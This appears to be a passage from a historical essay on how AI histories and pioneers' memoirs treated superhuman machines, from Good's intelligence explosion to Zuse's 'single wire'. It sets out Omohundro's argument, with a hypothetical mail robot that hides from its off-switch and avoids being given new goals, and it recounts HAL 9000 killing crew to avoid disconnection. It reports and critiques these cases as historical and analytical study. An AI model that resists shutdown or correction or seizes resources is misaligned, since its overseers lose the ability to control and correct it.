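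Crevier doesn't rank his possible futures, so a reader can't tell from them how much to worry. In his defense, the history he had just written was full of experts who had been too sure of themselves. Perry quotes him on the "plausible reasons in AI's early years for believing in its rapid progress". Computers did arithmetic hundreds of times faster than people, almost without mistakes, and in theory a general-purpose machine could carry out any computation that a person could. The predictions were still wrong, so Crevier was wise not to put odds on his scenarios, though he could have been as cautious about the year 2020.

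### From human-level machines to an intelligence explosion

By the time Nilsson wrote, sixteen years later, several people had published arguments about machines that surpass us. He organized his discussion around those writers in section 35.2 of his final chapter, "The Quest Continues".

In section 35.2.1, Nilsson argues that human-level AI was the aim from the beginning. As evidence he quotes Simon, who said in 1957 that the abilities of machines would increase rapidly until the range of problems they could handle was "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Oddly, the increase ends at the human level, and Simon gave no reason in this sentence why a fast-improving machine should stop there. Minsky wrote in 1961 of an era that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate. Nilsson quotes both men to show how ambitious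 the founders were. He doesn't comment on the idea of domination, and Minsky may only have meant that such machines would be everywhere.

Nilsson then writes that some people think human-level AI necessarily implies superhuman AI, and he quotes the 1965 passage in which Good introduced the intelligence explosion. Good argued as follows:

1. An *ultraintelligent* machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
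2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

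The first three steps are fairly solid. If people built the best machine they could, and it is a much better designer than they are, it can probably improve on their work. The weak point is the word "unquestionably", because the fourth step depends on how large each improvement is. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself. Ability then doubles about every seven generations. But if the easy improvements come first, so that each gain is half as large as the last (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), the machines never get more than about 21 percent better than the first one. Good gives no reason in this passage to expect the first pattern instead of the second. Nilsson had spent fifty years watching researchers try to improve on earlier programs, and readers would have benefited from his opinion of this step, but he doesn't give one.

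The condition in the last step is odd because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it. According to Fredkin, this was also McCarthy's solution, and it has the same problem if the machine has goals of its own. Good, who later became more pessimistic, may have had something more sensible in mind. The first machine might be docile even if its successors were not, and people could use the time to get its advice about them. They would then have to ask quickly, before the explosion in his fourth step was over.

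Nilsson quotes Good's condition and then moves on to the next quotation. He was right to include it, because without it Good seems to be announcing only good news for inventors. Writers still quote the condition with the passage. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it when introducing Bostrom's work on superintelligence.

Nilsson leaves out another sentence of Good's, which Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (The Decoder's text). In it, Good thinks someone will probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That date had passed by 2009. Nilsson could reasonably omit the prediction, since Good's argument doesn't depend on the date, but it would have reminded readers that people who reason well about an intelligence explosion may be bad at predicting when it will come.

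### Schwartz, Vinge and Kurzweil

Nilsson next cites the computer scientist Jack Schwartz, whom he calls a "sometime critic of AI". Schwartz wrote in 1987 that if people could create artificial intelligences at all, there was little reason to doubt that superintelligences would soon follow. These would explore mathematics, science and engineering far faster than people, or make plans and "take action on them with equally overwhelming speed". He expected a new economics, sociology and history to result, because humans had always had a near-monopoly on higher intelligence.

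Schwartz published this in "Limits of Artificial Intelligence", an article in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, a standard reference work. He was writing for researchers and wasn't trying to sell the technology. Nilsson's endnotes are enough to show that the prospect of superhuman machines had reached the technical literature by the 1980s.

Nilsson treats Vinge a little less carefully. He reports Vinge's prediction that a computer superintelligence would emerge by 2030, and explains the singularity as the time when technological progress becomes unimaginably rapid. Vinge cared more about the superhuman minds than the speed, which a reader of Nilsson could easily miss. In his essay, as The Decoder reports it, Vinge calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and says that without it we would only get a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed.

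The subtitle of Vinge's essay, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", appears in Nilsson's endnote, where he had to give the full title, but his main text says nothing about surviving. There Nilsson quotes Vinge on the speed of progress and on the possibility that large computer networks will "wake up". Vinge and Crevier publicly raised the prospect of an end to human supremacy within a few weeks of each other. Vinge presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium at the end of March 1993, and Crevier's book came out in April.

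Nilsson becomes openly skeptical when he discusses Kurzweil. He says that some of Kurzweil's predictions seem "rather outlandish" and that the idea of a singularity has provoked much derision, but he leaves readers to judge for themselves. As a sample, he gives the prediction that by 2045 machines will improve themselves in a runaway reaction, and technological advance will be explosive and "under the control of the machines". This is the only statement in section 35.2.1 that machines will be in control, and Nilsson presents it as an example of a derided idea before turning to a film of Kurzweil's book.

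Kurzweil's runaway reaction is Good's intelligence explosion with a date added, and Nilsson had quoted Good respectfully a page earlier. Kurzweil's prediction may deserve the laughter, because he reasoned from a general trend in technology, and a trend can end. But his date and his confidence make him sound outlandish, and rejecting both doesn't answer Good's argument.

Nilsson next discusses the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that wanted to confront the "urgent challenge" of the singularity, "both the opportunity and the risk". He doesn't say what the risk is. He mentions that Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research, also chairs another organization, which wants to foster "powerful and ethically positive" AI, and then turns to that organization's terminology.

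### The urge to build it

Nilsson's Section 35.2.2, "Controversies", discusses how to define human-level AI and whether it is worth pursuing. It does not discuss whether building superhuman machines is safe, as a reader might expect after Good and Schwartz. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, two AI researchers, thought human-level AI was not worth pursuing. They compared AI to aviation, in which engineers had succeeded without copying birds, and observed that "there is no shortage of humans".

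Nilsson answers that employers will always prefer a machine to a more expensive person, and that this will sustain "a strong and irresistible urge" to build machines that can do what people now do for pay. He adds that scientists will keep building models of the brain in order to understand it. If he is right about the urge, his earlier question, "But Should We?", matters little, because people will go ahead whatever the answer. Fredkin had reached the same conclusion by considering the Russians, and it frightened him. Nilsson uses it to argue that human-level AI will remain a research goal.

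He also proposes measuring progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. This is more useful than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Kurzweil and the software designer Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. But the employment test also influences what Nilsson worries about later, because if human-level AI means that machines can do everyone's job, the most obvious consequence is that people will lose theirs.

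In section 35.2.3, Nilsson discusses how to get there and recalls challenging researchers in 1996 to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building. The robot would have to learn tasks its programmers hadn't anticipated and stay on the job for a year "without being sent back to the factory for reprogramming". This is an excellent test of intelligence. It also means that the better the robot does, the more it does things its makers never planned, and the longer they go without correcting it. The people in the building can still teach and instruct it, so it isn't out of control, but Nilsson doesn't mention what they should do if it learns the wrong thing.

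Nilsson ends section 35.2.3 by saying he thinks we will achieve human-level AI, probably sometime in this century, and then asks, "But what if we do?"

### Omohundro's argument

Nilsson begins his answer in section 35.2.4 by supposing that superintelligent machines have become part of society, where they help us, entertain us and do much of our work. He asks whether we will have built a social order that prevents them from "fighting us and each other", and whether we can even define what it would mean for them to serve only socially acceptable goals. He asks both questions in his own voice, without referring to golems or talking statues.

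He then quotes Schwartz again, on what humanists and the public fear. Schwartz imagined dictators, small oligarchies or predatory nations whose power rested on robot armies and police. There is a good argument for this fear, though Schwartz doesn't spell it out. A tyrant has always needed many people to carry out his orders, and some may refuse. Robots would free him from that limit. Schwartz also feared that people with nothing left to strive for would sink into pure hedonism, and might come to see themselves as little more than primitive animals.

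Nilsson continues that Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, founded an organization called Self-Aware Systems to "confront these fears." But Schwartz feared dictators with perfectly obedient robots. In a Stanford lecture on November 1, 2007, which Nilsson cites, Omohundro was concerned about what AI systems would do on their own account. By putting the two together, Nilsson makes a warning about loss of control look like a response to human misuse.

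Nilsson gives Omohundro's premises and conclusion in a few sentences. With the steps between them filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. People will design AI systems to have goals and to be rational, which means choosing whatever actions serve those goals best.
2. Such a system will try to improve itself, because a better version of it would serve its goals better.
3. It can do nothing more for its goals once somebody has switched it off, so staying in operation helps with almost any goal.
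4. More computers, energy and money also help with almost any goal.
5. An effective system will therefore tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, even if nobody asked it to do either.

Suppose the only goal of Nilsson's errand robot is to deliver the mail, and someone plans to switch it off at noon. If the robot can foresee this and compares its options by how much mail gets delivered, it will rank hiding from that person above standing still, because hiding lets it deliver the afternoon mail too. By the same measure, it will favor having a spare battery or a second robot, whoever owns that robot, and it doesn't need to be angry, conscious or afraid of death to make any of these choices.

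In his first chapter, Nilsson printed Asimov's laws of robotics, the third of which orders a robot to protect its own existence. Asimov's engineers had to put that law in. If Omohundro is right, engineers will get self-preservation without asking for it, and they will have to make sure that it gives way when it should. Omohundro also offers a reason why machines would want something dangerous. Lewis Thomas gave none in his column, though he was horrified that machines would want things.

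The argument is strong but less general than it sounds. A chess program pursues a goal very effectively and never resists being unplugged, because it considers only moves on the board. The third step requires a system that understands its own situation well enough to plan around the switch. How its makers state the goal also matters. A robot that must deliver one letter and then stop has little use for a second robot. Omohundro also describes only a tendency, which other goals might outweigh. His systems try to be as effective as possible, while a real one might stop at a result that is good enough. Somebody who thinks that AI systems will have narrow goals, short plans and modest targets can accept most of the steps and not be very worried. Nilsson, however, had just asked for a robot that could plan and learn in a job that lasts all year.

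### Nilsson's reply

Nilsson's first comment is that these characteristics "remind us of HAL 9000", the computer aboard the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The comparison is more apt than he shows. After HAL learns that the astronauts intend to disconnect it, it kills most of the crew, and when the surviving astronaut wants to get back into the ship, HAL tells him that the mission is too important to let him jeopardize it. These events illustrate Omohundro's third step. But Nilsson doesn't mention what HAL does or why, so readers are only reminded of a famous movie villain when they most need to see that the argument doesn't depend on malice.

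Omohundro wanted engineers to build in *wisdom* as well as intelligence, by which he meant human values such as compassion and caring about human rights and property rights. He thought it "absolutely critical that we build these in at the beginning". Nilsson doesn't explain why the timing matters, but the reason follows from the argument. If the mail robot foresees that a technician will give it a new goal, such as watering the plants, it can also foresee that less mail will get delivered. It then has the same reason to avoid the technician as to avoid the switch. If engineers left the values for later, the system might prevent them from adding any.

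Nilsson replies that these are "valid concerns", but that people will first have to agree on what they mean by human values. He thinks this will be tough, because differences about values often lead to wars.

He has found a real difficulty. Omohundro's own short list includes property rights, which people have fought revolutions over. A machine that imposed one nation's idea of human rights on everyone else would look to some of them like one of Schwartz's dictators.

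But this disagreement among people is a problem for Omohundro's remedy. None of the five steps assumes that people agree, and the mail robot will avoid the switch whether its owners are at peace or at war. As with McCorduck's remark about "our" values, the disagreement is one more reason to worry.

The reply also overstates how much agreement is needed. People who disagree about religion and property still mostly agree that they don't want a machine to seize the power supply or prevent anyone from switching it off, and engineers could start there. Nobody has to wait for agreement before building a machine, either. A laboratory can build in its own values or a government's, or forget to build in any, and the irresistible urge that Nilsson described in 35.2.2 suggests that somebody will.

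Nilsson passes over a second difficulty, on which he was an authority. Even if everyone agreed on a list of values, somebody would have to express it in a form that a machine could use. Earlier in the same chapter, he describes Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing out millions of small pieces of knowledge by hand. Compassion is probably harder to write down than the facts in Cyc. Nilsson comes close to this problem at the start of section 35.2.4, when he asks whether we can define socially acceptable goals, but when he later replies to Omohundro, he treats it as a matter of negotiation.

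### The reader who looked for "friendliness"

Soon after Nilsson published his history, a reader discussed it in a post titled *Nils Nilsson's AI History* on LessWrong, a site where many people worried about advanced AI. The reader wanted to know whether academic researchers took any interest in such worries, and considered the book one data point because Nilsson had headed the field's main professional association. The reader found mentions of the singularity and the Singularity Institute, but none of *friendliness*, "even under other names", and asked whether anyone else had found any.

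People in that circle used "friendliness" to mean that a system has goals that are good for human beings and keeps them as it improves itself. Nilsson doesn't use the word this way. The closest he comes in section 35.2 is to describe some laboratory projects as "HLAI-friendly", meaning that they are likely to help bring about human-level AI.

The reader was wrong about the other names, though. Omohundro's "wisdom" is very close to friendliness, and his insistence on building it in from the start is one of the main reasons people wanted friendly AI. Nilsson's phrase "socially acceptable goals" raises the same question. The reader's page references stop at the Singularity Institute, in section 35.2.1. The paragraph on Omohundro comes several pages later, in section 35.2.4, under a heading about possible consequences.

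The paragraph is easy to miss because it takes up only about a tenth of section 35.2.4, in a book of more than 600 pages. The post also makes two fair complaints about the passage on the institute, that Nilsson never spells out "the risk" and that he gives the impression Goertzel was in charge, which the reader did not think he ever had been. The reader added that Nilsson evidently didn't regard such questions as off-topic. The book shows that one senior researcher in 2009 knew the argument for loss of control and thought it valid, but did not think it needed more than a paragraph.

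### Rights, music and jobs

After Omohundro, Nilsson turns to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who wanted to program an "artificial conscience" into military robots to keep them from killing the wrong people. Arkin thought that such robots might behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do now. Nilsson remarks that many people consider it unethical to be on a battlefield at all. He doesn't connect Arkin's work to Omohundro's problem, but an artificial conscience might help there too, if engineers could build one that also kept machines from resisting shutdown or acquiring resources.

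He then says that human-level AI raises "many other interesting questions", such as whether machines will have rights and whether they can own property, appear in court, write music, feel pain or be conscious. He says that whether they receive rights and legal powers "will be up to us humans", just as people have decided that corporations may have certain rights and that children may not.

This is how the law works, but here it assumes the answer to the question Nilsson opened the section with. If machines might fight us, or protect themselves and gather resources against our wishes, then some of these decisions may not be up to us. Within two paragraphs of calling Omohundro's concerns valid, he again assumes that machines will wait for us to decide.

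Much of the rest of 35.2.4 is about minds. The composer David Cope wrote programs that analyzed a composer's style and recombined its elements into new pieces, and anyone could download 5,000 of their Bach-style chorales. Nilsson thinks that recombination might be the basis of all creativity. Minsky argued that "consciousness" is a suitcase word, into which people pack many different mental activities. Nilsson believes that machines will someday argue convincingly that they are conscious, and says that he would then have to accept their claim just as he accepts ours. But these discussions of creativity and consciousness don't help with the mail robot, which has a reason to avoid the switch whether or not it is conscious.

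When Nilsson returns to the consequences for people, he writes that some of them will "emerge gradually". One is our dependence on the Internet, trading programs and weather models, which fewer and fewer people understand. This puts us in the "precarious position of having to trust them". Here he is warning in his own voice about existing machines, and he is more specific than he ever is about superintelligent ones. But "gradually" is surprising after Good's explosion and Schwartz's overwhelming speed. Nilsson doesn't contradict them, because he is describing only some of the consequences. However, a society can adjust to gradual changes as they come, and he never discusses what it would do about sudden ones.

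He ends with jobs, expecting total production to rise as machines take over people's work, and says that society will have to find ways for everyone to enjoy "a just share" of the wealth. For details he relies on the economist Robin Hanson, who compared automation to a rising sea. Tasks that people do best, such as gourmet cooking, stand on high ground, and tasks that machines do best lie under water. As machines get cheaper and smarter, the water rises. This hurts the people whose tasks it covers, but it raises the value of the remaining human tasks, because they complement what the machines do. If the water eventually covered everything, most people could no longer live on their wages, but Hanson thought that even a small part of the greatly expanded wealth should allow them to live comfortably.

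The arithmetic is plausible. If machines made the world a hundred times richer and people kept only 2 percent of the total, they would have twice what they have today. But they would keep that share only if whoever controlled the wealth let them. In Schwartz's nightmare, the owners of the robots have no need to. Omohundro argues that the machines themselves tend to acquire resources, and 2 percent of a very large economy would be a valuable resource. Hanson's conclusion holds if people still decide how the wealth is divided, but Nilsson gives no reason to think they will.

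Nilsson ends his story "on that optimistic note." He lists the field's main achievements, then returns to Aristotle's tools from his first chapter. He looks forward to the historian who will someday report that we have tools that perform our tasks, "either at our bidding or [themselves] perceiving the need".

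## Memoirs of the first generation

Memoirs are a sensible place to look for fears that McCorduck, Crevier and Nilsson had no room for. A scientist's private worry is part of his own life story, whereas a historian has to decide whether it belongs in the story of a field. But people usually write memoirs late in life, when they already know how things turned out.

### Wiener's automatic factory

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, spent much of the Second World War working out how to predict the path of an aircraft so that guns could hit it. Afterwards he gave the name *cybernetics* to the study of communication and control in machines and living things. He was not one of AI's founders, but he warned the public about automatic machines before the field had a name.

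Wiener (1956) describes these warnings in "Moral Problems of a Scientist. The Atomic Bomb," the fourteenth of seventeen chapters in *I Am a Mathematician*. He dates the start of his worry to the fall of 1944, when he realized that high-speed computing machines would soon make automatic factories possible. His example is pasting labels on tin cans, a job a machine can do because an engineer can specify every motion in advance. He thought nobody should miss such inhuman labor, but that a sudden change could cause the worst unemployment the country had yet seen.

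Wiener considered keeping his ideas secret, then decided that they belonged to the times and that other people would publish them anyway, perhaps with less attention to the dangers. He concluded that he should tell everyone, whereas Fredkin, who later reasoned in much the same way about AI, concluded that the right people should build it first. The first two union officials Wiener approached were friendly but would not pass his ideas on to their members. He had more success with managers, whom he addressed in 1949 and 1952, and with Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers. By the time he wrote the memoir, he was fairly hopeful. Young people no longer wanted dull factory jobs, the military was training many of them as technicians, and he thought it possible that the automatic factory had come "just at the right time".

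Wiener also worried about war. When a colleague asked for information about his work for military purposes, Wiener refused and sent his refusal to the *Atlantic Monthly*. He then withdrew from a Harvard conference on computing machines, which the Navy was helping to sponsor. The organizer, Howard Aiken, crossed out Wiener's name on the printed programs, and reporters came to ask why.

Throughout this chapter, the machines do what their owners want, although Wiener had already written about loss of control in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He describes that book in the memoir as a more popular account of cybernetics "with the social elements underlined". It warned that a machine able to learn would not be obliged to decide as we would have. He compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive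 it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. Wiener repeated the warning in the journal *Science* in 1960 and in *God & Golem, Inc.* in 1964.

He may have left it out of the chapter because it was an argument rather than something that had happened to him. He may also have wanted to keep a magic paw out of the story of his career. Two chapters earlier, he complains that much of the public took cybernetics for science fiction and sensationalism. He had loved Jules Verne and H. G. Wells as a boy but thought modern science fiction "an infinitely slicker and more pernicious article".

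Much of what Wiener says about the unions in his memoir can be compared with what he wrote at the time. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) had already described union officials as unprepared for the larger questions, in a passage that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints. He added that he and his colleagues were in a moral position that was "not very comfortable", and the memoir is consistent with this.

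The memoir is milder than some of Wiener's earlier writing. In 1949 he wrote an essay that went unpublished for decades. The blog Beyond THC quotes it from a New York Times article by John Markoff. Wiener wrote that if people combined the new machines with the way factories currently valued human beings, they were in for "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". He had reason to become more hopeful over the next few years, because Reuther and the managers had begun to listen. But the memoir alone would give a reader little idea of how alarmed he had been.

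### Zuse's single wire

Konrad Zuse told McCorduck in 1976 that AI was playing with fire. He had first published his memoir in German in 1970, and an English translation, *The Computer*, appeared in 1993. The chapter on his early machines ends with a section called "Thoughts on the future", and the war breaks out in the next chapter.

In the memoir's best-known expression of unease, Zuse reportedly wrote that his early computers lacked only a single wire, symbolically speaking, to let the results of a calculation affect the program, and that he hesitated to connect it. People could see what the machine was able to do and keep it under control as long as the wire was missing, but once it was connected, it would be hard to say where to stop.

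The Z3, which Zuse completed in 1941, illustrates what he meant. It read its instructions one after another from a punched tape and kept its numbers in a separate memory. Whatever numbers it computed along the way, it carried out the instructions in the same sequence, so anyone who could read the tape knew beforehand exactly which operations the machine would perform and in what order.

The missing wire would have run from the results back to the program, and it could have done two different things:

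1. It could let the machine choose its next instruction, which engineers call *conditional branching*. For example, if the result of instruction 40 is negative, the machine jumps to instruction 70. The program now has two possible routes. With twenty such choices in a row it has 2 to the power of 20, or just over a million, and nobody is going to check them all by hand.
2. If the program is in the same memory as the numbers, the machine could also change the instructions. Instruction 70 might say "add" when the run begins and "subtract" by the time the machine gets there, so reading the original program is no longer enough to know what it will do.

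Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can always tell whether a program on this kind of machine, given unlimited memory, will ever print a given symbol. Zuse worked independently of Turing, so if he was already uneasy in the 1930s, he had noticed for himself that such machines are hard to predict.

A machine can be unpredictable without being out of control. Nearly every computer since then has had Zuse's wire, and people still switch them off. But Omohundro's argument depends on something like the wire, because the mail robot can't avoid being switched off unless its conclusions can change what it does next. A machine with goals of its own would need the wire to adapt its plans, but the wire doesn't give it those goals.

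It is unclear whether unease really held Zuse back. IEEE Computer Society's *Konrad Zuse* prints a talk he gave in Sweden in 1987, in which he said that he and his colleagues decided around 1942 to build the next machine, the Z4, and that it was to have conditional branching. He also said that air raids and shortages of staff and materials delayed the work. According to History of Information's *Key Contributions of Konrad Zuse to the History of Computer Design*, the Z4 had a conditional branch added when it went to the technical university in Zurich, which was in 1950. So Zuse was planning one form of the wire during the war, and the machine had it once there was a customer. He may still have had scruples about it, and an inventor looking back might prefer to remember those, but a shortage of parts would explain the missing wire equally well.

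In the same talk, Zuse said it had been clear to him that a machine could store programs, and gave this as one reason why programmable memory "had already been patented by 1936". Copeland and Sommaruga (2015), in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, examined his unpublished papers from 1936 to 1945 to find out what he had said. They concluded that there was more to his early ideas than cautious historians had allowed, but they could not endorse the stronger claim that his 1936 patent application described a machine with its program and data together in changeable memory. The wire was supposed to make this possible, among other things, so when Zuse first thought of it affects how early he could have been uneasy about it.

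Konrad Zuse's memoir also contains a more cheerful ambition. His son Horst Zuse quotes him as wanting to take systematic steps toward an "amplification of intelligence". McCorduck had similar hopes for the computer in 1985. Wanting a more powerful tool is consistent with being nervous about one particular way of building it.

Zuse's wartime work raises a different worry, about human misuse of machines. At the Henschel aircraft company he designed a special calculator with about 800 relays (electrically operated switches) for producing the Hs 293, a radio-controlled missile. The missile's wings needed fine adjustment, and workers had been doing the calculations by hand, day and night. Wiener, by contrast, refused to share his ideas partly because he didn't want them used in guided missiles. Zuse said in 1987 that near the end of the war he and his colleagues learned of the terrible conditions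 in the underground works where V1 and V2 weapons were being built, and refused to leave the Z4 there. But Copeland and Sommaruga cite a 2010 article in Der Spiegel which found that he was more deeply involved in the Nazi arms industry than people had believed.

### Simon's maze and the talk of 1957

Herbert Simon organized *Models of My Life* (1991) around the image of a maze. In the "Herbert Simon" chapter of her memoir, *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck explains that Simon saw life as a series of turns. A person chooses one, can't go back, and doesn't know what is ahead. People have goals, but often vague ones, which "do not guide the search so much as emerge from it". A reviewer in *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991) thought readers would come away seeing AI as a deeply personal enterprise and a "science of self-reflection".

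Simon was describing people, but he also believed that people and computers could think in the same way. If so, a machine that searched as he did might also discover some of its goals on the way, and its makers could not have approved those goals in advance. Simon's maze therefore suggests one way machines might acquire the independent goals that Fredkin expected.

The clearest evidence of Simon's view of machines that surpass people is a talk he gave in 1957, which he wrote with Newell and published the following year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the famous part. Simon told his audience that he did not aim to surprise or shock them, if that was still possible in an age of nuclear fission, and then said that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create". The next sentence is Nilsson's source for Simon's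 prediction that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

At the end of the talk, Simon went further and said that people would have to consider their role in a world where machines surpassed them in intellectual power and speed. Fortunately, he said, the same research would also teach people how their own minds worked, and he hoped that this understanding would advance faster than the machines. So in 1957 one of the founders of AI publicly predicted that machines would surpass people, in a talk to professionals about research methods and without referring to a golem or a robot play.

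Simon treated it more as a challenge to human self-understanding than as a danger. The hope he offered has some merit, because people who understand their own minds may be better at deciding what they want from machines. But they would still have to get what they want, and Simon didn't discuss what would happen if a faster and more powerful mind wanted something else.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print to the vocabulary. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that he called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those words. Simon and Newell answered that they meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". They were arguing about whether machines could think, not about what would happen if machines surpassed humans.

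In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His memoir came out in 1991, six years after that deadline. An autobiographer might treat such a forecast more gently than a critic would, so the early texts are better evidence of what he expected than anything he could say about them in the memoir.

### Good's change of one word

I. J. Good began his 1965 article on the intelligence explosion with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He seems to have changed his mind later. The evidence is in *Our Final Invention* (2013), a book by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat.

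According to Barrat, Good wrote a short account of his life in 1998, when he was in his early eighties and the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. He wrote it in the third person, and nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's former assistant. In it, Good quotes his opening sentence, says he wrote it during the Cold War, and adds that he now suspects "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he wrote that people were lemmings.

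Good kept his argument for an intelligence explosion but changed his estimate of the outcome. In 1965 he had made a good outcome depend on the machine being docile enough to explain how to control it. By 1998 he apparently no longer expected people to wait for a docile machine, because each country would fear that another would get there first. This race led Good to expect the worst, whereas Fredkin, who had seen it in the 1970s, thought it was a reason to build AI carefully.

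The new sentence doesn't quite work if read literally, since humans could go extinct in many ways that don't involve a machine. Good was fond of wordplay, and changing one word in his own most quotable sentence is partly a joke. He also wrote only that he "suspects" the change is needed. But he gave a reason for the change, and the remark about lemmings is consistent with it, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole thing as a joke.

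The note is better evidence than most memoirs in one respect, because Good separates what he thought in 1965 from what he thought in 1998 and doesn't claim to have been worried all along. Its weakness is that it reached the public through one writer, Barrat, four years after Good's death, in a book that argues that AI is dangerous. The note supported Barrat's argument. This doesn't suggest that he altered it, but it would be better if readers could see the document itself.

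### Hindsight and the documents

Wiener's memoir shows how hindsight can shape an account even when the writer is honest and the events are recent. He explains that he dictated his books to a secretary and that, with his unusually good memory, "the absence of notes is no handicap". He then fills several pages with thoughts about Hiroshima, including the chance that officials had wanted the bomb used to justify its cost, the impossibility of keeping it secret, and the public's future suspicion of scientists. He writes that all these ideas and others passed through his mind "on the very day of Hiroshima", and that the whole pattern of the witch hunt of the last eight years became clear to him that same day. He probably did feel dread that day, but the events of the next ten years added a great deal of detail to his account of it.

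Wiener also seems to have lost track of the order of events. After mentioning the fall of 1944, he introduces the *Atlantic Monthly* letter and the quarrel with Aiken, and only then turns to the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. A reader would suppose that he took his stand against military work before the bomb fell. But the *Atlantic Monthly* printed the letter in January 1947, the same month as the Harvard conference. The memoir contains a clue to the date, since Wiener says the conference followed one marking Princeton's bicentennial, and Princeton was founded in 1746. His refusal therefore came after Hiroshima. The letter refers to the experience of the scientists who had built the bomb, so his refusal looks more like a response to events than foresight.

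This was an easy mistake to check because Wiener had made his refusal in public. The others are harder.

| Memoir | Time from the events to the telling | Main fear | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1956 | About 2 to 10 years | Unemployment and military use | His printed letter, his correspondence with Reuther, his articles on automation |
| Zuse, from 1970 | At least 25 years | Loss of control | His workbook, patent applications and successive editions of the memoir |
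| Simon, 1991 | 34 years from the talk | None in the talk, though he predicted surpassing | The printed talk, his letters and papers |
| Good, 1998 | 33 years from the article | Surpassing and loss of control | The award records, his articles between 1965 and 1998 |

The most useful comparison for Wiener's memoir would be something he wrote for other engineers in the same year. The bibliography in IEEE Computer Society's *Norbert Wiener* lists one candidate, a 1955 article on automation by G. S. Brown and Wiener. If he was more worried there, he may have softened the memoir for the general public.

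The best place to look for signs that Zuse was nervous about his machine is his workbook, which has entries from June 1938. Silence in his patent applications would prove very little, because an inventor applying for a patent describes what his machine can do and has no reason to mention that it makes him nervous. A private notebook is more likely to contain a doubt. Copeland and Sommaruga report that much of Zuse's unpublished work is in an old-fashioned German shorthand, so reading it takes some skill. They were looking for the origins of the stored program, so someone would have to reread the same pages for his feelings about it. It would also help to know whether the wire was already in the 1970 edition or only in a later one, by which time many other people were worrying about computers.

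Simon is the simplest case because his talk is in print. Readers have to rely on Feigenbaum's memory for Simon's announcement of a thinking machine.

It is unclear when Good changed his mind. If he was already pessimistic in his articles "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers" (1970) and "Ethical Machines" (1982), he was only putting an old opinion more bluntly in the 1998 note. Otherwise, he changed his mind late, possibly after seeing others, such as Vinge in 1993, draw frightening conclusions from his idea.

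Hindsight can make a pioneer sound more worried than he was, since nobody wants to look as if he missed the danger. That may have happened with Zuse. Wiener's 1956 memoir instead understates his fear, which was much greater in 1949, and he left his most original warning to his other books.

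## Memoirs by the researchers of deep learning

Deep learning trains a many-layered network of simple mathematical units by showing it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the connections between the units to reduce those errors. The network learns its rules from the examples, so nobody writes them.

For decades most AI researchers thought deep learning was hopeless, and the few who disagreed got to know each other well. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born psychologist turned computer scientist, and Terrence Sejnowski, a physicist turned neuroscientist, invented an early learning method together in the 1980s. As Hinton tells it in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), they agreed that if only one of them won a Nobel Prize for it, they would split the money. When Hinton won in 2024, Sejnowski refused his half, so they used it to endow a prize in Sejnowski's name for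 young researchers with crazy theories of the brain.

Yann LeCun was a student in France when he met Sejnowski at a 1985 symposium in the Alps. Hinton later sat on his thesis committee and took him on in Toronto, according to Laurent Bloch's review of LeCun's book, JFB's *Un livre de Yann Le Cun* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, who had emigrated from China as a child, led the creation of ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs. In 2012 Hinton and his students won the ImageNet contest with the type of network LeCun had designed, and the rest of the field soon accepted the approach.

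All four have since given their own accounts of the field, and they disagree about whether machines might escape human control. Each of them helped build the technology they are arguing about, so ignorance of computers doesn't explain their disagreement, as McCorduck and Feigenbaum could say it explained much of the opposition in 1983.

### How much room the fear gets

Sejnowski's first book on the subject, *The Deep Learning Revolution*, came out in 2018. In *Why data is the new oil*, adapted from the book, Sejnowski (2018) recalls that people used to say computer vision could not compete with a one-year-old. He reports that computers now recognize objects about as well as most adults, and that some cars drive themselves more safely than an average sixteen-year-old. The passage describes machines overtaking people one skill at a time, and nothing in it is frightening. Technica Curiosa's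 article about the book, *Terry Sejnowski on the Future of Machine Learning* (2018), calls him "cautiously optimistic".

Two years after ChatGPT appeared, Sejnowski (2024) gave machines that surpass people their own chapter, "Superintelligence", in *ChatGPT and the Future of AI*. It is the ninth of fourteen chapters and belongs to the part on transformers, the type of network behind the chatbots. It follows "Mathematics" and "Infrastructure" and comes just before "Regulation". Crevier and Nilsson left such machines for their last chapters, after they had covered the engineering, whereas Sejnowski treats them as one more thing a reader needs to understand about the technology.

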